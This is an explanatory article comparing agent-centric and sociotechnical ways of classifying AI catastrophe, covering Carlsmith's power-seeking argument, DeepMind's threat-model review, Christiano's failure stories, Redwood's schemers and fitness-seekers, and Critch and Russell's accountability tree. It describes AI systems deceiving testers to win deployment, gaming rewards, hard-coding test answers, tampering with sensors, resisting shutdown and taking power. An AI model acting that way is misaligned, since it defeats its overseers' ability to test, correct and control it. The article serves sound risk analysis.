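# Agent-centric and sociotechnical ways of classifying AI catastrophe

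## What is being classified, and the two ways of doing it

In AI safety, a threat taxonomy is a set of categories for stories about how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Researchers call each story a threat model. According to *Threat Models*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wants a threat model to describe both how people come to build an AI system of very general ability and how that system then leads to disaster. In one familiar story, a company trains a system that learns to deceive the people testing it. In another, a terrorist group gets an AI model to help it make a pathogen. Other stories have no villain. Firms automate because their rivals do, until humans no longer have much say in the economy. Whoever draws up a taxonomy has to decide which of these stories belong together.

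Writers use different thresholds for catastrophe. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible, and they classify harms from which humanity never recovers separately. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) prefer the term "societal-scale" harm, which includes large-scale damage to a financial system. The arguments about categories seem to apply at either threshold.

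Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, who presented their database in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), had collected 74 taxonomies covering 1,725 separate risks by its March 2026 version. They expect developers to use the categories as a checklist in design reviews, auditors to structure their audits around them, and regulators to use them to help define phrases like "high-risk AI systems". They also suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI systems with technical standards. Reclassifying a risk would then change the remedy, and probably also whom people blame for the harm.

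Categories are also used to divide up research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, names four areas of risk but addresses only two, misuse and misalignment. It sets aside structural risks, which arise from interactions among many parties, partly because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer can do little to create. This is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but it leaves threats classified as structural for others to address.

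Critch and Russell judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Covering every case is not enough. They point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would produce two categories that are exhaustive but useless.

### The vocabulary

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not intend, but usage varies a good deal. Shah and colleagues restrict the word to harm that a system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Under their definition, an AI agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake but is not misaligned. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses systems powerful enough to transform the Earth unstoppably, and calls such a system misaligned only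 if humanity could not survive its deployment.

Critch and Krueger also introduced a way of counting the parties, with the humans first and the AI systems second. *Single-single alignment* means that one AI system reliably does what its one user or owner wants. The owner can be an institution if it is united enough to act like one person. *Multi-multi* describes many AI systems serving many people. An assistant that sells shares exactly as its owner asked is a single-single success. If a million such assistants all sell in the same minute, the resulting trouble is multi-multi, even though each assistant may have done what its owner wanted. Shah and colleagues would count most such harms as structural.

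*Sociotechnical* thinking treats the AI system together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules around it as the thing that fails or works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI system" to include data pipelines and user interfaces, but also procurement, review and approval procedures, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces. The reason for such a broad view, according to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), is that harm can emerge from the interaction of technical, human and structural factors, so a system's safety depends on its context. For example, a medical model might be safe in a clinic where a doctor checks every dose but dangerous in one without that check.

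*Intent* is the hardest of these words to define. In its plain sense, it is what a person or an organisation sets out to bring about, while an AI system has goals. Slattery and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the goal is pursued by a human or an AI system. By that definition, a company that foresees its product injuring some customers, and sells it anyway for the profit, causes the injuries intentionally. Critch and Russell distinguish harm that someone foresees from harm that someone wants. Much of the disagreement over blame is about cases that fall between the two.

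### Accidents and misuse

For some years most people in the field used two categories, each with a founding document. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described an accident as a situation in which a system built to meet a designer's objective produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, though in every case the designer would be the one to fix the problem. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the robot has to guess which stray objects are rubbish. Or the objective may be right but the learning goes wrong, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

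*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) did the same for misuse two years later. It considered only scenarios in which an individual or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, with the aim of undermining someone else's security. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The section on scope in the 2018 paper excludes threats from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, which the earlier paper had not covered either. Its examples are a race to the bottom on safety between competing groups, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster. Brundage and colleagues called such threats real, important and urgent, but left them for others to study.

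Allan Dafoe, a co-author of that paper and then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, took up the omission a year later with the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot. In their Lawfare essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that the split between accident and misuse had become the prevailing approach. They objected that people using either category tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. People who look for causes there will also look for remedies there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

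Ngo (2024) also criticised the split between accident and misuse, but for a different reason. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, he argued that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to do something on its own. What follows looks much like misalignment, and many of the defences, such as monitoring, are the same. Ngo would replace both terms with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of it. This removes the line between accident and misuse but keeps the focus on a culprit, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had questioned.

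### Structure and agency

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, with little room to pause. Many argue that the war that followed came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example only needs to show that a technology could do harm in a way that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes.

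On their account, the perspectives differ in the change people imagine when they use each one. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines a malicious individual with other motives, or without access to the technology. Someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, changing one agent (any decision-maker, human or not) makes the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. Social scientists know this as the contrast between agency and structure, where structure is the environment and the incentives in which agents act. The question that divides the perspectives can be called the *one-agent counterfactual*: would a single person, firm or system have averted the harm by acting differently? *Structural risk* is risk that comes from the incentives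 and relations among actors and would remain if any one of them behaved differently.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off. Without the skier who triggered it, this particular avalanche would not have happened, but the slope would be just as dangerous and the next skier could trigger another. The counterfactual test is therefore ambiguous, because removing a cause can prevent one disaster without reducing the risk of such disasters.

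The 2019 essay is about the level of risk, whereas Shah and colleagues, again including Dafoe, define structural risks as harms that arise between several agents and that would still have happened if a single person had acted differently, or if a single AI system had been better aligned or more tightly controlled. Their definition counts AI systems as agents and is narrower. If any one of four competing firms could have stopped a disaster, the disaster is not structural under their definition, however strong the pressure on all four to carry on. Neither version settles who counts as one agent. For example, a legislature that could have changed everybody's incentives is, on one reading, a single party that failed to act.

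One of the structural perspective's two questions is how AI changes structure. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let a rival track previously hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if the fighting involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They find similar mechanisms in economics, where AI could lead to monopoly if it favours big companies.

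The other question is how structure changes AI, that is, how existing pressures shape what people build and deploy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to career and market pressures behind the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained a speed advantage. Policymakers in that position may deploy the weapons despite knowing that they are prone to accidents.

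This second question makes it hard to treat structural risk as a third category, because it also applies to risks in the other two. An unsafe car can be both a technical failure and a product of bad incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a lens for looking at any risk. The post adds that if structure is only a lens, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommends the post as a primer but still puts that proportion at a large majority. In a later comment, Whittlestone's co-author doubted that the abstraction was worth the confusion, and wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

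The 2019 essay is probably better read as proposing a lens, since it asked analysts to complement the old categories, not scrap them. But people have mostly added a box. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its systemic chapter covers labour markets and human autonomy. Grey and Segerie use misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. An extra box covers AI's effects on structure, but it is less useful for classifying structure's effects on AI, since a malfunction that a company risked because competitors were close behind still goes under malfunctions. Grey and Segerie partly fix this with a list of "risk amplifiers", such as race dynamics and corporate indifference, that worsen every category.

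### What the dispute is about

Few people in this debate deny that systems, people and incentives all contribute to a catastrophe. Critch (2021) argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that the agent-focused and process-focused views are compatible but suggest different interventions, as chemistry and biology do when they describe the human body. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI", but they still call the model's good performance necessary, though not sufficient. On the other side, Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, but concede that this simplifies matters. They put 21% of the risks they coded under "other" because the source was ambiguous or described an interaction between the two.

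The two approaches disagree about which of these contributors should define the categories and which should be details within them. Suppose two laboratories race to release AI agents, both cut their testing short, and one of the agents wrecks a payment network while pursuing a target that nobody meant to set. Someone who classifies by the system will group this with other cases of badly specified goals, including those from laboratories under no time pressure, while someone who classifies by incentives will group it with other races, including those in which every product did what its buyers wanted. Both descriptions are true, but the choice between them tends to affect who studies the case, what rules they propose and whom they hold responsible.

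Broadly, one can base the categories on either the AI system or the sociotechnical system around it. The second approach has produced three kinds of scheme.

An *agent-centric* scheme sorts catastrophes mainly by which AI system went wrong and what it was trying to do. An *accountability-based* scheme sorts them by whose actions led to the harm, whether one party or many acted, and whether anyone intended it. A *process-based* scheme sorts them by the self-sustaining social or economic process that produced the harm, regardless of who carried out the steps. An *organisational and institutional* scheme sorts them by what failed in the companies, regulators and rules around the system, such as a warning that never reached anyone with the power to act on it.

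## Sorting by the misaligned system and its goals

People who prefer agent-centric categories think that a capable AI system with the wrong goals is a different sort of hazard from a faulty machine or a badly run market. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) worked through the reasoning one premise at a time. The report concerns a single outcome, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity although nobody meant them to.

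### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It has *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough for the system to work out what it would gain from, say, extra computing power, or from stopping people who want to switch it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but does not qualify, because its model covers only the board.

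Each premise covers the period up to 2070 and is conditional on the earlier ones being true. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| Premise | Credence in 2021 | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Capability, and how useful it is |
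| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Goals |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Goals and power |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Power |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | What the systems would do with their power |

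Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. The first four premises give a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, but in 2021 he thought humans would more likely than not contain even a failure of that size. Treating the first premise as now settled and keeping the other figures gives about 8%. Carlsmith asks readers not to rely much on the numbers.

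In this argument, people's actions explain how a system with certain properties comes to exist and to act. People build the systems for profit, cut corners to keep up with competitors and respond too late to early accidents. Even the premise about incentives depends mostly on the system. Carlsmith gives it 80%, mainly because planning and awareness seem useful for work like running a company. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that specialised tools without those properties can do the work instead. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts its version of the argument in much the same way: people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, such systems may be inclined to seek power, and they could succeed in disempowering humanity.

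The claim that a misaligned system will seek power needs a separate argument, because a system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a controller for an electrical grid that should supply two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the controller does not hack into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take over, so they can find and correct the fault.

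Carlsmith expects more capable planners to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. This is the hypothesis of *instrumental convergence*. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space and rewarded them only for hiding and finding, yet both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. Few people devote their lives to getting rich, but Carlsmith argues that this owes a lot to how hard power usually is to get, since most would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

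He presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and lists it among the points where the argument is most likely to mislead. For example, training might produce systems that pursue flawed objectives but never consider plans to grab power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also present power-seeking as following only under certain assumptions.

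### Why an adversary gets its own category

The strongest reason for a separate category is that a power-seeking system with the wrong objectives would resist attempts to fix the problem, perhaps with more skill than the people working against it. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Carlsmith writes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to avoid the clean-up.

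This makes testing much less informative. Engineers can trust a bridge that has carried heavy loads because it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A strategically aware system whose goals differ from its developer's has a reason to pass the developer's tests, since passing leads to deployment, which gives it more influence. If it is better at deceiving its testers than they are at detecting deception, good results are weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith finds the closest parallel in computer security, where defenders must also plan against someone who studies their defences.

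He also recounts an experiment in simulated evolution that shows a crude version of the problem. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the inputs so that they could no longer recognise it easily. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them avoided deletion.

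Misalignment also makes it harder to learn from accidents. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it only to avoid lies it expects them to catch. A more capable system would make fewer visible mistakes whether or not anyone had corrected its objectives, so a falling number of accidents would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for most technologies. There may also be less room for trial and error. Aviation became safe after many crashes, each limited in extent, whereas a system that copies itself and gathers resources is more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain the longer it spreads.

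If this is right, the category passes Critch and Russell's test for a taxonomy, because it points to particular interventions. Suppose one trading system loses a bank's money by misjudging a share price, and another loses it by secretly moving funds to pay for computing power. The bank may lose the same amount in both cases, but better forecasting would have helped only in the first. Preventing the second requires defences that still work when the system knows about them, as does guarding against a misaligned system in a power station or an army.

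The contrast with a faulty part seems secure, but the contrast with a market is less so, because firms find ways around new regulations all the time. Ofria's organisms also defeated his test without planning, through selection alone. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are closer analogies than nuclear waste, but says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A planner is still different because it can anticipate a countermeasure before anyone has tried it, while selection has to find a way around by trial and error. That difference is important for a developer designing a test, but it is a weaker reason to treat everything without a plan as passive.

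### Causes and paths in DeepMind's scheme

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on any particular account of how a system acquires the wrong goals. By contrast, in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), Kenton, Shah and six DeepMind colleagues sorted ten threat models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to catastrophe.

One of their two technical causes is *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose, but in a way they did not want. In a standard example, designers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The other cause is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations, even if the system acts competently. Suppose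 developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and if the arrow is somewhere else in a new maze, it will go there. A better reward would have corrected the boat's behaviour, but the reward in the maze was already right, and the developers needed more varied training mazes.

The scheme also has two paths, misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems. Eight of the ten threat models take the first path. Carlsmith's is one of five that combine the two technical causes. Another of the eight, from Cohen and colleagues, relies on specification gaming alone. In it, an agent rewarded for keeping a room at the right temperature discovers that its reward depends on the sensor's reading, so it tampers with the sensor. The remaining two threat models take the second path,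 and Kenton and colleagues put both under specification gaming. These two are Critch's Production Web, in which automated companies outgrow human control, and a story by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

This scheme therefore treats interaction between systems as a path to catastrophe, and the cause is always some fault in the goals the systems pursue. It has no category for a disaster in which every system did what its owner wanted. That restriction is reasonable, since Kenton and colleagues set out to cover only misaligned AI and judged each threat model by how well it helped them choose alignment research projects. But it is a poor fit for Critch's story. By their own summary, he wants people to look for control loops in the world, such as competitive pressure to produce more, and to intervene there instead of repairing particular agents.

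They mainly object that Carlsmith's argument leaves out how people come to build the system, which makes it hard to turn into concrete research questions. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah calls an account of how the system gets built crucial if solutions are to apply to real systems. One advantage of sorting by technical cause is that it gives researchers topics they can study today, such as reward design or the variety of training data.

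### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Agent-centric categories are easiest to apply when one system deceives its makers and seizes control. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought failure would probably not happen this way. He described two other scenarios, one slow and one sudden, and called them the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means building systems that try to do what people want.

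In the slow story, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can easily measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. A police force wants less crime but measures complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first crime falls as these numbers improve, but later the numbers improve because automated systems hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers only make them think that their money has achieved something. People notice some of these problems and correct the measures, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. Countries that slow down fall behind. There may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

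The sudden story adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training, because pleasing its overseers helps it gain influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of automation failures that people could not recover from, and the systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. Alternatively, military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

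The sudden story clearly belongs with Carlsmith's argument, and Kenton and colleagues put it there. The slow story has no single culprit, and Christiano admits that in the short term it looks much like corporate lobbying. In his view it still counts as misalignment because the systems are pursuing something other than what people intended. When a reader suggested in the comments that AI-powered propaganda might drive everyone effectively insane, or that human groups might use AI to build terrible utopias, he applied the same test and classed these as separate problems. By this test, a disaster can count as misalignment whether it is fast or slow, and whether it involves one party or many.

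That criterion works well for the police case, since the force wanted safety and got a false sense of it. It works less well for Christiano's corporations. If a company wants profit and its AI earns it by capturing regulators, the AI is aligned with its owner, and the conflict is between the company and everyone else. The slow story therefore seems to mix misalignment with failures that would occur even if every system did what its owner wanted.

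Kenton and colleagues were also unsure whether the systems in Christiano's slow story seek power. The original text is ambiguous, though Christiano's later comments suggest he thought they did. The reviewers nevertheless analysed a version without power-seeking, because many people understand the story that way and because it differs most from the other threat models. They found that version less believable, again because it has no adversary. People might simply keep improving their measures, and the result might be no worse than a familiar society with selfish shareholders and corrupt officials.

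Christiano keeps to his broader picture in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He says a system that schemes to outmanoeuvre humans is a possible source of risk, but thinks trouble is more likely to come in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

### Recent versions of the view

The approach remains common among people who work on the systems themselves. In 2025, Shah and colleagues kept misalignment as one of Google DeepMind's four areas of risk. That November, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, which amounts to working on his third premise, the one about goals.

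There is also more evidence about real systems now than Carlsmith had in 2021. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely try to score well in ways their developers did not intend, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems. The piece describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the product of a motive to do well in training and evaluation. So far these examples support the premise about goals better than the premise about power, because hard-coding an answer raises a model's score without making the model harder to switch off.

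Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends agent-centric sorting by dividing misaligned systems according to their goals. The goal of a *fitness-seeker* is influence through deployment, or something close to it, such as a high reward. A *schemer* pursues that influence as a means to some further goal. A *kludge* has a patchwork of other motives that produce the same behaviour. In training, all three behave almost exactly as the training process rewards, so classifying them by behaviour, or by who was responsible for the system, would group them together. Separating them is useful because they may behave differently later. A schemer, for example, has a reason to stop cooperating once cooperation no longer serves its long-term goal.

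### Many systems and mixed intentions

Carlsmith rejects the assumption of a single system, although this way of sorting may seem to assume one system, built by one developer with one intention. He counts his trillion dollars of damage across all systems, and humanity could lose power to many systems that compete and cooperate with one another. He points out that chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world.

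A system can also be made up of several programs or agents. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive with separate programs for generating plans, predicting their effect on earnings, predicting whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and dividing them into tasks. None of the programs is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but the combination plans strategically to do so. Christiano similarly writes in *What failure looks like* that his worry about influence-seeking applies whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

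This answers the objection about numbers, but if a whole economy can count as the thing that plans, then whether a catastrophe came from an agent or from a process depends partly on how it is described. Agent-centric categories are most useful where people can identify a system with goals of its own and change those goals, and an economy can't be retrained the way an AI system can.

The assumption of a single intention is harder to defend. Carlsmith treats the people who decide on deployment as if they shared the same intentions, which he says is for simplicity. He also limits his report to cases in which one person or a group delegates to an AI system, and disagrees with Critch, who wants the field to concentrate on many systems serving many people. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if researchers solved alignment in the first, "single-single" case, but does not argue for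 this. When a developer, a customer and a regulator want different things from the same system, "unintended" has no clear meaning until someone decides whose intentions count.

The category also leaves out some AI catastrophes, as Carlsmith himself says. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, estimates the risk of both kinds if people develop AI with very general abilities by 2070. It gives about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of such a system, and about another 6% from all other AI-related causes. These estimates are rough, but if they are right, about half of the risk falls outside the category.

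Carlsmith discusses a further difficult case in a footnote, in which a developer thinks a system will quite probably seek power, does not want it to, and deploys it anyway. He counts the result as unintended, but concedes that this is not particularly principled. His scheme therefore groups this developer's case with that of one who tested carefully and was deceived. An agent-centric scheme can group them because the two systems did the same thing for the same reasons, but a scheme based on accountability has to separate them.

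## Sorting by who is accountable and whether they meant harm

In TASRA, Critch and Russell separate Carlsmith's two developers by whether they expected their technology to pose a substantial risk to society, regardless of the systems' goals. The developer who tested carefully and was deceived did not expect such a risk, while the one who deployed a system despite thinking it would quite probably seek power did.

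They base the taxonomy on accountability because they think it is closely tied to where people should look for new risks and what kinds of policy might work. They also complain that most papers on societal-scale harm had concentrated on a single misaligned system, which leaves out harm from interactions among many systems and from misuse of otherwise aligned ones.

### Five questions and six types

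The format comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way something can fail. An engineer starts with the outcome to avoid and splits it into cases by testing a condition. The condition is usually whether some part was working, but it can be more general, such as the temperature of the room. If the cases at each split cover every possibility, the end points of the tree do too. In TASRA, the outcome to avoid is societal-scale harm caused by AI technology, and the conditions are facts about the people who created the technology.

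| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
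| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

Every question has two answers, so any disaster should end up under exactly one of the six types. When Critch announced the paper, he called this tree its most important figure and hoped the paper would make the case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. But exhaustive categories are easy to produce, as the prime-number example shows, so the scheme's value depends on whether these six types are worth separating. Critch and Russell illustrate four of the types with fictional stories.

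In *diffusion of responsibility*, many parties contribute to a harm and none is primarily responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists develop and publicly release an algorithm that answers questions about a person using information anyone can find or buy. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Regulators try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle to argue against the use of public information. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and social media discussion of the arrests then feeds back into its predictions. Critch and Russell's other story of this type is the Production Web.

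A harm is *bigger than expected* if one group created the technology but did not think it would affect society much. In one story, a social media company trains a text generator to produce hate speech so it can test its filters. The generated text leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse the best insults. In another story, developers test an advice chatbot for six months, get excellent reviews and release it for free. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often tells them to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together. The developers did not foresee this because they had not recruited groups of friends for their test.

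In *worse than expected* cases, the creators wanted a large effect and expected it to be good. In one story, a company gives its billion users an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains the reasoning behind them. The helper learns from which drafts people send, and people send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might be jealous or offended. People take years to notice the pattern, and by then many users have become secretive and distrustful. In another story, governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties. It learns to keep their staff engaged by settling short-term disputes, while the agreements become so complex that the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

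*Wilful indifference* covers creators who foresee a harm and accept it as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. In one example, a company called X-corp uses an automated system to test changes to its product. The system learns to gain users by getting people to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off a change because the strategy is so profitable. An outside auditor finds no fault, because nobody can interpret the testing system and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible.

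Critch and Russell tell no story about criminal weaponisation because they think it is easy to imagine. They mention that someone could adapt software for piloting delivery drones so that the drones carry explosives, or alter a therapy program to inflict trauma. Under state weaponisation, they discuss war, especially drones that could kill large numbers of people.

They propose different remedies for each type, which is some evidence that the categories are useful by their own standard. For diffusion of responsibility, they want institutions that can observe how algorithms interact worldwide, because a single company might be unable to notice the harmful pattern. They compare this to lead in food. Nobody can detect the amount in one meal, so people rely on a regulator to test for it. For harms that are bigger than expected, they want AI systems to take account of how many copies of them are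 running. If a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person gets a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would make the park horribly crowded.

Critch and Russell recommend countering wilful indifference with audits and with AI systems that auditors can interpret. They suggest scrambling a program's code so that criminals cannot remove its safety check, although the rigorous methods for doing this were too inefficient to be practical in 2023. For harm caused by states, they propose research on AI tools that help negotiate treaties. They also write that indifference makes all the earlier types of harm more likely. If so, audits would help with those as well.

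### What the creators knew

The treaty mediator and X-corp's testing system have much the same flaw. Each learned to make people dependent on it because that improved the numbers it was learning from. Critch and Russell put them in different categories only because X-corp had been warned. A harm can therefore change category while the product stays the same. When X-corp's employees first complained, a harm that had been worse than expected arguably became wilful indifference, though it is hard to say whether the company now expected the harm or only some of its staff did. The change would matter a great deal to a court but would be of little help to an engineer trying to repair the system.

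The question about expected risk also gives an awkward result for companies that take the danger seriously. Critch and Russell open their paper with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A company whose leaders signed it could hardly claim to have seen no substantial risk. If one of its systems then caused a disaster that nobody intended, the scheme would classify the disaster as wilful indifference, even if the company had spent heavily on safety. The scheme has no type for people who foresee a risk, try hard to reduce it and fail. A critic might reply that building such a system at all is a form of indifference, but the five answers do not settle that judgement about blame.

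None of the questions is about what the AI system was trying to do. Critch and Russell do discuss deception, and they note that a system may have an incentive to stop its user from turning it off. They also describe what they call racketeering, in which a system creates new problems for its user so that the user depends on it more. But they discuss all of this under "worse than expected", as difficulties in getting one system to serve one person. As a remedy, they suggest an *assistance game*, in which the system aims to serve the user's preferences, is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from the user's behaviour. Deceiving the user would then be a poor strategy, because it would distort the system's source of information.

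A system that lies to its developer and takes power from humanity therefore falls into the same category as the email helper, as long as the developer expected good results. This seems to be the scheme's biggest weakness. The email company could probably have caught its problem by asking users how they felt about their email. Carlsmith argued for a separate category because some systems would anticipate such a check and give whatever answer kept them in use.

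The questions are also hard to apply because they concern the people who created the technology, while other people often do the harm. Suppose terrorists use a company's AI model to help them make a pathogen. If the company is the creator, the attack falls under worse than expected, or perhaps wilful indifference. Critch and Russell would presumably call it criminal weaponisation, since their drone and therapy examples also involve harmless products that somebody else modified. Yet they list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under bigger than expected. The story about predicting arrests has a similar problem. One group of scientists created the algorithm, so a literal reader might answer yes to the first question and never reach diffusion of responsibility. The story fits that category only if the employers and police who used the algorithm count as creators too.

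Critch and Russell run into this problem in a footnote about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. They write that it might be better viewed as "worse than expected", or perhaps as "criminal weaponisation". The first category makes sense if the tree's questions are about Microsoft, and the second presumably refers to the users who provoked the abuse. The tree should give one answer for each event, but it can do so only after someone has decided whose actions the questions are about.

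### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Critch and Russell's main real example of diffusion of responsibility is the flash crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. In their account, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that drove prices down, and humans then stepped in and reversed the damage. This summary is reasonable, but investigators have also identified two more specific contributors, and which category the crash belongs in depends on how much weight each of them gets.

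Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that October. According to passages of it reproduced by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m., in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, and these were worth about $4.1 billion. The group was selling them to hedge shares it already owned.

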